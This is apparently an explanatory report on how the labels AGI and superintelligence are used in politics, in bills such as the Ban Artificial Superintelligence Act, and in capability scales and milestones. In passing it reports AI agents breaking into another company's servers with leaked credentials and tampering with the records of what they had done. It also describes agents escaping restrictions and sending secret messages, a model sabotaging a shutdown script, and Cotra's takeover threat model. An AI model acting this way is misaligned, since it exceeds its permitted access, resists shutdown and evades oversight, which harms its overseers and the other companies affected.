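Companies adopted the term "super intelligence" unevenly, often depending on the audience. Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Some companies told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" with the president and the federal government, while others did not expect the term to spread beyond those settings. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, began calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Lawler sees the rebrand as an attempt to escape the public backlash against AI and data centres, which leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear will slow the technology down.

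On October 8 Trump wrote that the White House regarded anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" as the enemy. Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, calls the term a "litmus test of fealty" and says executives have little choice, because refusing could hurt their companies and shareholders. Companies began to respond within weeks. 문 (2026), in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, reports that Microsoft kept "AI" in its quarterly results but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders, while Amazon and Alphabet stayed with "AI". Zuckerberg told investors that Meta wanted to deliver personalised SI to everyone, but he had been promising personal superintelligence for over a year, so listeners could not tell whether he was complying with Trump or repeating his own slogan.

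The damage is limited because the order covers only the executive branch and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts as they are. Giella found that even executive agencies mix the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not use "SI" either, except for a model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was defending the older meaning, so it has some support among legislators.

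The order may still have lasting effects. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. A narrow definition could restore the distinction between today's AI and much stronger AI, but one that only renamed AI would write the confusion into law. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, warns of problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

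### The charge that both words are sales talk

Some critics would say that Trump only did openly what the industry had been doing for years. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". A company can raise money by claiming that AGI is months away, and the claim gives governments that believe it "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the harm AI does now. The institute's evidence includes Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, which investors valued at $30 billion before it had anything to sell.

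Hanna, a sociologist, and Bender, a linguist, think the term "AGI" is useful because it is vague. They argue that it inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it, and that it serves as cover for "abandoning the current social contract". One of their examples is a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. They say promises of AGI helped motivate the ban, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

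In *Deep hype in artificial general intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes a kind of overpromising in which stories about a technology that does not exist yet make it seem both desirable and urgent. Nobody can try the technology, as they could a launched product, so the promise can survive for decades. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital thrives on this uncertainty, and that the stories sideline democratic oversight by making regulation look obsolete. Son's remark at the Stargate launch fits this pattern well, because he was already looking beyond AGI before anyone had shown that it existed.

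In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) makes the same charge against the word "intelligence". John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a funding proposal for a summer workshop, largely to set the project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha thinks the name has misled people since then because it leads them to compare software with minds. When OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reporters wrote of "breakouts" and "rogue agency". These are metaphors, as Sinha says, but it is at least as alarming to say literally that software got into another company's servers without permission and tampered with the records of what it had done.

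If McCarthy was already choosing names with funders in mind in 1955, the problem is older than the terms AGI and superintelligence and would probably outlast both. AI Now gives another example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme driven partly by fear of Japan. Its supporters overpromised without using the term "AGI", and the programme failed to meet its own goals.

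The technical half of this critique is much less convincing now than it was in 2025, when AI Now wrote of the "shallowness" of current models and cited scholars who think AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does draw on fifty years of human number theory, but so would any proof a human mathematician found. The political half does not depend on what AI can do. If a government waited for AGI and so neglected people who are losing their jobs now, that would be a mistake even if AGI arrived when expected.

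Many of the people who use these words have nothing to sell. Good and Gubrud wrote about such machines years before anyone could invest in them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Sinha mentions that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned publicly from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who give up well-paid jobs are unlikely to be promoting their employers. Some of the belief inside the companies also looks sincere. Hanna and Bender relate that Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around OpenAI's office, where the audience was the company's own staff.

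AI Now responds that even sincere warnings can help the industry, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful, draw attention to them and encourage a race with China. It claims that those who fear AGI most loudly have done as much to speed up the industry "as anything or anyone else", but it does not measure this effect. Lawler's account of the rebrand is partly evidence against this view, because the industry would have less need of a friendlier name if frightening talk about AI were simply good advertising. But job losses and data centres also feed the backlash, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contribute.

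Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask what problems a person who promises or threatens AGI wants to paper over. That is a sensible question to ask Son or Altman, but the answer cannot show whether they are right. Someone who sells smoke alarms has an interest in frightening people about fires, but a warning from that person may still be true, and the way to find out is to check for a fire.

### What the public takes the words to mean

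Much of the argument about labels rests on guesses about how ordinary people hear them. Altman's critics fear that "AGI is here" will sound reassuring, and Trump hopes "super" will sound better than "artificial", but there is little evidence that either is right.

Lawler cites a YouGov poll from the week of the executive order in which 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term for the technology and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes in Trump's own poll on Truth Social, but the voters were Trump's followers and the only alternative he offered was "superior intelligence". Neither poll mentioned AGI or asked what people thought the terms meant.

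A simple experiment could directly test how the two terms affect people's views. Researchers would give two randomly chosen groups the same description of an AI system, calling it AGI for one group and superintelligence for the other. They would then ask both groups how capable and dangerous the system is and what the government should do about it. Another survey could ask people to define each term in their own words. No well-known study appears to have done either. General polls on AI can't substitute for these studies, because someone can be worried about AI without having heard of AGI.

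The closest experiment tested more familiar words. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they changed only the term for an automated decision-making system. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. Names can therefore change how people judge an identical machine, but the studies do not show whether "AGI" or "superintelligence" would frighten them more. A government planning to use either word in a public warning could run the same experiment on it first, at very little cost.

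## Superintelligence as a legal definition: the bills in Congress

A prosecutor has to prove that a particular system fits a legal definition of "superintelligence," whereas pollsters can let respondents decide what the word means. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the boldest attempt in Congress to write a legal definition. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who heads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate).

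The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States. It would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Companies would have to pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke it.

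### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released on the day of the announcement, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. One covers AI whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a "broad range" of domains or tasks. But most writers use "AGI" for AI that merely matches people. S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill on defence planning, defined AGI in almost the same way, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50. The summary's standard for superintelligence is arguably lower, since a "broad range" of tasks can be far fewer than most tasks.

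Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day and that Greg Brockman thought it could qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the sponsors would have classed the model as superintelligence.

The wording seems to have changed before the bill reached Congress. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, also use "exceeds", and Stan writes that the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Any one reporter might have dropped "match" for brevity, but it would be odd if all four had.

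The change would create only a very small exemption, for systems that exactly match people. A model that matches people will probably exceed them after its next update, and Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine able to reproduce human intelligence would probably surpass it. The reported definition also omits the "far" or "much" in older definitions of superintelligence, so any lead over people would be enough. A system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would very likely exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, so the bill would make OpenAI's original goal a crime to carry out.

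Roll Call says superintelligence generally means AI beyond AGI, but the bill treats the two as one category. A voter who had learned the two labels and heard that Congress was banning ASI would wrongly assume that AGI stayed legal. The Future of Life Institute's petition defined superintelligence much more narrowly, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so someone could consistently sign the petition and oppose the bill.

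Whether the "exceeds" definition covers Astra depends on which humans a court compares it with. Astra probably exceeds the average adult in a majority of cognitive domains. It does not exceed professionals, since it fell short of their standard on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. The blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) concludes that no current model qualifies, partly because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. But a system can fail at many such tasks and still exceed people at most others.

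The phrase "domains or tasks" creates another difficulty, because counting domains and counting tasks can give different results. Suppose an official lists ten domains containing 1,000 tasks in total, 700 of them in mathematics and programming. A model that beats people at every task in those two domains, and at nothing else, wins on 70% of the tasks but in only 20% of the domains. A prosecutor would count tasks, and would have a better argument than a developer who counted domains, because the definition contains the word "or".

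### Systems that someone could easily modify

The September 3 summary also covers AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. Without a clause like this, a developer could evade the definition by disabling one of a superintelligence's abilities before an inspection and restoring it afterward. American gun law closes a similar loophole by defining machine guns to include weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, and a gunsmith can show a jury how long that conversion takes.

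An AI model can become easy to modify in new ways after it is finished. DeepSeek published a research paper on how it had turned V3 into the much stronger R1. If a law had banned models as capable as R1 and anything easily modified into one, that paper would have made V3 illegal without any change to V3's parameters.

Changes to a model's harness, the software around it, can matter just as much. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the harness, and swapping a harness takes far less effort than training a model. To know whether a new model was legal, a developer would have to predict every harness that anyone might later write for it. The clause closes a loophole, but companies could no longer tell in advance whether the law covered them.

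### Whether an AI could overthrow humanity

The alternative definition drops the comparison with human performance. It covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as examples, and Stan and Cappelletti report that the bill as introduced also mentions the destruction of humanity.

This definition is much closer to what the sponsors are worried about. A machine that could defeat every government would meet it even if it could not count coffee mugs reliably. Nobody has shown that a current model could do anything like defeating a government, so on a natural reading this definition would not ban Astra. The summary treats undermining the government as one way to disempower humanity, and propaganda alone would hardly do that. But a prosecutor might argue that "undermining" is loose enough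 to cover a chatbot able to write good propaganda.

It is doubtful that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would qualify, though Ganglani thinks it arguably would. The definition requires AI that can also execute the plan, and such a model leaves a person to make and release the pathogen.

Checking whether an AI meets the definition is harder. Officials can't directly test whether an AI is able to overthrow the government, and the answer also depends on what people have connected it to. A model that couldn't carry out any plan in isolation might be able to with bank accounts, internet access and ten thousand copies of itself. An inspector would have to look for narrower abilities that any such plan would need, such as breaking into computers and deceiving people, both of which are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics.

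### The six precursor characteristics

The most detailed criticism of the bill is a November 2026 article by Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Schlangen quotes the introduced text, under which a trait counts as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence. The text names six such traits. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays one or more of the six. Using the system only inside the company would count as deploying it.

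Schlangen and Roll Call together identify five of the six. The remaining one is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, names as a reason to ban a system.

| Characteristic | What current AI can do | Would the bill ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Complete 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development with only high-level supervision | Very likely |
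| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers with leaked credentials | Yes |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Explain much of the relevant science, often behind filters | Probably, unless the filters count as part of the system |
| Deceiving humans | GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73% of Turing tests | Yes |
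| Modifying its own functions | Rewrite the software that runs it, if it has access | Yes, if that software counts as part of the system |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script in 2025 tests by Palisade Research | Yes, for models that do this |

The figure for Anthropic comes from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which adds that it had been 1% five months earlier. Schlangen thinks a prosecutor would find "automate" easier to prove than "greatly accelerate" because it involves no question of degree, but automation is also a matter of degree, since an AI can automate some parts of research and not others. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A developer could therefore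 argue that its AI automates many research tasks but not "the process" of research, the bill's term.

The developer would then have to dispute that "greatly accelerate" applies, and would probably lose, because METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly due to AI. Cotra (2026) interprets that estimate as meeting Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

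Some of the other traits are so broad that, read literally, they cover programs nobody fears. Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players in 2019, could bluff, which is a way of deceiving humans. A spam filter that retrains itself whenever a user marks a message as junk modifies its own function. Ganglani similarly argues that self-improvement comes in degrees, and that software that automatically searches for better training settings does a weak form of it. A court would probably refuse to jail anyone over a spam filter, but it would need to base that refusal on the bill's text.

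The term "uplift" also needs a minimum amount, measured by how much further a person gets with the model than without it. A chemistry textbook gives some help to a person who wants to make nerve gas, and so does any model trained on one. Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no minimum.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats precursors differently. It lists them by name. One of them, thiodiglycol, can be made into mustard gas but is also useful in ink, so factories may make it for peaceful purposes if they declare large quantities and admit inspectors. A chemist can test whether a drum contains thiodiglycol. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit its precursors outright, and no comparable test exists for most of them.

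### Whether the bill outlaws today's AI

Schlangen argues that the bill would criminalise AI that laboratories already have. Schlangen's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who complained when they announced it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

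Ganglani's claim that nothing on the market meets the bill's definition of superintelligence doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Schlangen is mostly referring to the precursor list. The list would matter more in most cases, since a prosecutor who could show that a model hacks into computers would not need to prove that it exceeds humans in most domains.

A decent argument supports reading the list more narrowly. Courts try to interpret a law so that none of its parts is pointless, and this bill creates a charter system for companies that build advanced AI. If every advanced model were already illegal, the department would have almost nothing to charter. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests a company could repair its model instead of destroying it. But a judge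 would struggle to justify this reading, because a ban on possession leaves little room for a company to keep a dangerous model while repairing it.

The penalties make the uncertainty more serious, because an engineer could face 20 years in prison. Ganglani contrasts them with the EU AI Act, under which the largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, an expense a company can budget for. The sponsors made the penalties this severe deliberately, and compare them with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

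Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it. A student who downloads a powerful open-weight model to help with her homework may possess a system with several of the traits, but she probably doesn't know it, so a jury should acquit her. A laboratory that has tested the same model for hacking and published the results would struggle to claim that it didn't know. The companies that test most carefully would therefore be the easiest to convict. The sponsors' plan reduces this problem by having the department itself monitor frontier systems at every stage, but the ban might apply before the department had any staff.

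A vague criminal law can also be unconstitutional. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that named four kinds of crime and then added any other conduct with a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court held that this wording did not give fair notice of what it covered. The bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is no clearer, since arithmetic and good memory could also lead to it. The bill is easier to defend if its six characteristics are a complete list rather than examples.

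### The case for an early and broad ban

The sponsors would largely accept the criticism that their bill applies to existing AI, because existing AI is part of what alarms them. Their press release describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. A law that applied only to systems smarter than everyone would not cover such a failure.

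Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough and, in the words Stan quotes, "You hit the brakes." The comparison is most persuasive if the driver is in fog and cannot tell where the edge is. Defining the edge exactly is then of little use, and the sensible thing is to stop well before any place it might be. On this view, a definition that also covers AGI is better than one that covers only superintelligence, because the extra breadth provides a safety margin.

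That margin has a drawback, which Casar tries to limit. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the abilities that make AI useful in medicine overlap with the ones on the list. A model that can predict how proteins bind to human cells can help design a drug or a toxin, and a ban on capacity would cover the model whatever its maker intended.

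The sponsors have a stronger argument from the companies' own promises. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology exceeded their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The press release says none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. Each promise also lets the company judge whether the condition has been met while it is competing with the others. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He is right that a restaurant doesn't get to inspect its own kitchen. But the comparison also counts against the bill's wording, because restaurants can read written hygiene rules beforehand.

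Some of the bill's supporters work in the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both statements support the aim of the ban without defending its definition, so someone could agree with them and still want a different text.

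Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, took roughly that position. Roll Call reports that he credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would start immediately, even if China had not agreed to one.

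The ban's breadth also raises a question of candour. Many people think of superintelligence as something that does not exist yet, so a law with this name would go further than they expect. The sponsors may have good reasons to stop work on today's most advanced AI, but if Congress wants to prohibit models that can hack into computers or speed up AI research, it can say so in the title.

Schlangen reports that by November Casar was proposing a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and that he thought it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill could leave out "superintelligence", but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that S. 5493 uses once without defining.

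The choice of definition would determine whether the skinny bill took effect now or later. The AI Security Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean fully automated improvement that needs no human intervention. By that standard, Anthropic's current research would still be legal, because people direct it. If Casar reused the phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" from S. 5493, the skinny bill would probably prohibit what Anthropic already does.

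### Superintelligence as something to plan for

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which uses the term "superintelligence" but would not ban the technology. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

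A compute threshold determines which developers this affects. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure. A company could therefore tell whether it had to submit a model for testing without knowing what superintelligence is. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of "advanced", but Congress would have to approve it.

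S. 2938 also defines superintelligence, including long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. The published Sanders–Casar summary does not mention autonomy. A model that could answer any question better than an expert, but acted only when asked, might be a superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar definition but probably not under S. 2938.

Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a recommendation for permanent federal oversight. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, the testing programme would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including possible nationalisation. This requires a forecast, which officials can make with a rough definition. If they prepare for superintelligence and it never arrives, the government will have wasted some staff time, but no one will have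 been imprisoned as a result.

The rough definition would no longer be good enough if Congress acted on the plan to nationalise the development of superintelligence. The government would have to know which companies were developing it, and each of those companies would have a reason to argue that its system didn't meet the definition. Hawley and Blumenthal have postponed the problem of defining superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar tried to solve. This is reasonable if officials learn something useful from the tests in the meantime, but risky if superintelligence arrives before Congress has considered the report.

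### Bills about advanced or dangerous models

Three other proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The powers Transformer describes depend on whether a model is advanced or dangerous, and none requires a finding that the model is AGI or superintelligence.

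Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement resembles the approval stage of the Sanders–Casar bill, but the MONITOR Act doesn't include that bill's permanent ban. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

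"Advanced" and "dangerous" are also vague and still need definitions. But a regulator that judges danger can assess one model at a time, on evidence from its own tests, and revise its decision when a developer fixes a fault. It does not have to compare the model with humanity as a whole. Such a regulator could easily decide that a model was dangerous if it was very good at breaking into power stations and mediocre at everything else, but that model would fall outside a definition of superintelligence that compares AI with people in most domains.

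The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit requires two measurements on the same scale, but no labels for the starting and final levels of capability. Finding that scale would be difficult because AI improves at different rates in different subjects. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, about as long as the entire interval between automated coding and superintelligence in some forecasts.

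Representative Jay Obernolte's discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act*, defines AI without comparing it with the best or the average human. Part of its definition covers systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". A self-driving car would qualify, as would Astra when it works alone. This definition works for identifying AI in general, but a law aimed at the most powerful models needs a further test.

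| Bill | What its main powers apply to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Superintelligence, any system with a precursor characteristic, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, not passed |
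| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models, with a power to block dangerous ones | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models and their developers, including how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. S. 5493 and S. 2938 will both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could rewrite the definitions first.

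## Replacing the labels with levels, milestones and capability thresholds

If those sponsors rewrite their definitions, they can choose from many other terms. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists 69 terms for advanced AI and 101 definitions of them. Some alternatives to AGI and superintelligence grade AI on a scale, while others name a single event, describe the effects AI would have or refer to a particular ability.

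### Grading AI instead of drawing one line

The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. It rates systems on two axes, generality and performance. Generality is the breadth of what a system can do, and is rated as either narrow or general. Performance is how well the system does those things compared with people, and has five levels above "No AI".

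| Level | Performance | Narrow example | Matching definition of a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Many older definitions of AGI, including Legg's |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None named |
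| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | The AGI of OpenAI's charter |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, although it may do much better on some. In September 2023 the best language models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI". The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at tax law, a system would have to match the median tax lawyer, which is much harder than matching the median adult.

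The scale does settle some disputes. Someone who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models and someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter can agree that they mean different levels and stop arguing about the word.

The levels do much less to reduce vagueness. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master, and they propose no test. Their wording is also inconsistent. A level requires a certain performance on "most" tasks, but they later expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". A model that reached the median on 60 tasks out of 100 would be Competent by the first standard but probably not by the second.

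The choice of tasks matters even more. If officials took their tasks from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-6 Astra would match professionals on only about a fifth of them and would stay at Emerging, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023. It would be near the top of the scale if they took the tasks from theoretical physics instead. Morris and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended that developers publish each model's mixture of levels.

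Grading has also produced more scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that Google DeepMind's scale treats generality as either present or absent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) adds five levels of autonomy. A regulator who combined these two scales with Google DeepMind's five levels of performance would have 125 categories. Forrester and Google DeepMind also use the same label differently. Forrester's "competent AGI" needs only to be effective in a specific domain under close supervision, while Google DeepMind's has to equal the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

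*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to settle such arguments with numerical thresholds. To count as "Self-Improving AI", for example, a system must keep improving for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. "Baby AGI" is one level higher, and "Full AGI" is one above that. Seven days is easy to measure, but a government would also need a reason to use seven days rather than seventy, and the number itself doesn't provide one.

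Morris and colleagues were inspired by the levels of driving automation, which work in policy because they determine who has to pay attention. At level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it signals. A percentile does not determine anyone's duties, so the driving levels are more like the separate autonomy scale in the same paper, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent. Autonomy is partly a choice, since a hospital could let a model suggest prescriptions for a doctor to approve or let the same model issue them. A regulator could forbid the second use without deciding whether the model was AGI.

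### A profile instead of a grade

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory, reasoning and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the sample the system beat. A system might beat 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, and its profile would show both figures without averaging them.

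Burnell and colleagues' approach resembles the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the lists differ, including on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues gave speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out because it depends partly on hardware. The comparison group has also changed since 2023, from skilled adults to adults in general, so "50th percentile" now has two meanings within one company. A system that solved legal problems better than half of all adults could still be worse than nearly every lawyer.

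A profile is more informative than a level, but nobody can yet complete one reliably. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so developers may have trained on them. A profile also leaves out what a system tends to do, so two models could have identical profiles even if only one of them resisted being shut down.

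The method also casts some doubt on the top of the older scale. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. A standard of "better than every human" depends on such a maximum. That standard is still much lower than the one Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which involves tens of thousands of experts. Shane Legg is an author of all three papers.

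### Milestones with a consequence attached

Toner thinks people use "AGI" mainly to predict either that AI still has a long way to go or that everything will change once AGI arrives. For the second prediction, she recommends naming the event that would bring the change and explaining why it would. She offers four options.

| Milestone | What it means | Consequence, according to Toner | Policy question |
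|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | AI does all the work of developing better AI | A possible intelligence explosion | Who should supervise this research, and who can stop it? |
| AI as adaptable as humans | AI can learn unfamiliar work as well as a person can | Possibly massive, irrecoverable job loss | Will retraining still help, or do people need another source of income? |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI can maintain and reproduce itself without people | It could dispense with people | How much of the industry that AI depends on should people keep running? |
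| AI with moral status | AI whose own interests matter, perhaps because it is conscious | Radical changes in how people treat AI | What protection does AI deserve? |

These milestones can be reached in any order, unlike the levels of a scale. A government can prepare for one without having a view on the others.

When tractors replaced farm workers, the workers or their children moved into factories and offices to do work that tractors could not. The second row uses the word "irrecoverable" because AI that learned each new job as readily as people do could take the new jobs too. But the milestone leaves out cost. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet its best run cost more than 1,400 times as much as a human attempt. An AI as adaptable as a person but a thousand times as expensive would leave most people in work.

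Ajeya Cotra gives the fullest account of self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, power stations and robots it already had. It would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build somewhere to house them. Writing in early 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and probably would within ten.

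Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could run a power station would soon lose its own electricity, so it would have to be self-sufficient before deliberately causing human extinction, unless it did not mind destroying itself. A takeover could come earlier, because AI systems might control people and still rely on their labour, and Cotra warns against delaying safety measures until self-sufficiency is obvious. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few humans are. The milestone therefore has a vague boundary, as AGI does, but people who disagree about whether it has been reached at least mean the same thing by it.

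AI with moral status differs from the other milestones because no test of ability can establish it. Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness from their definition of AGI partly because scientists do not agree on how to detect it in a machine. Naming this milestone separately is still useful because it lets policymakers set aside a question that may never be settled when a policy does not depend on the answer.

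A milestone can also be easy to check but have little bearing on policy. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months, as Morris and colleagues recount. A bank statement would show whether the AI had succeeded, but not whether it had built a good business, made a lucky bet or swindled somebody. A government would respond differently to each.

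### Transformative, powerful and frontier AI

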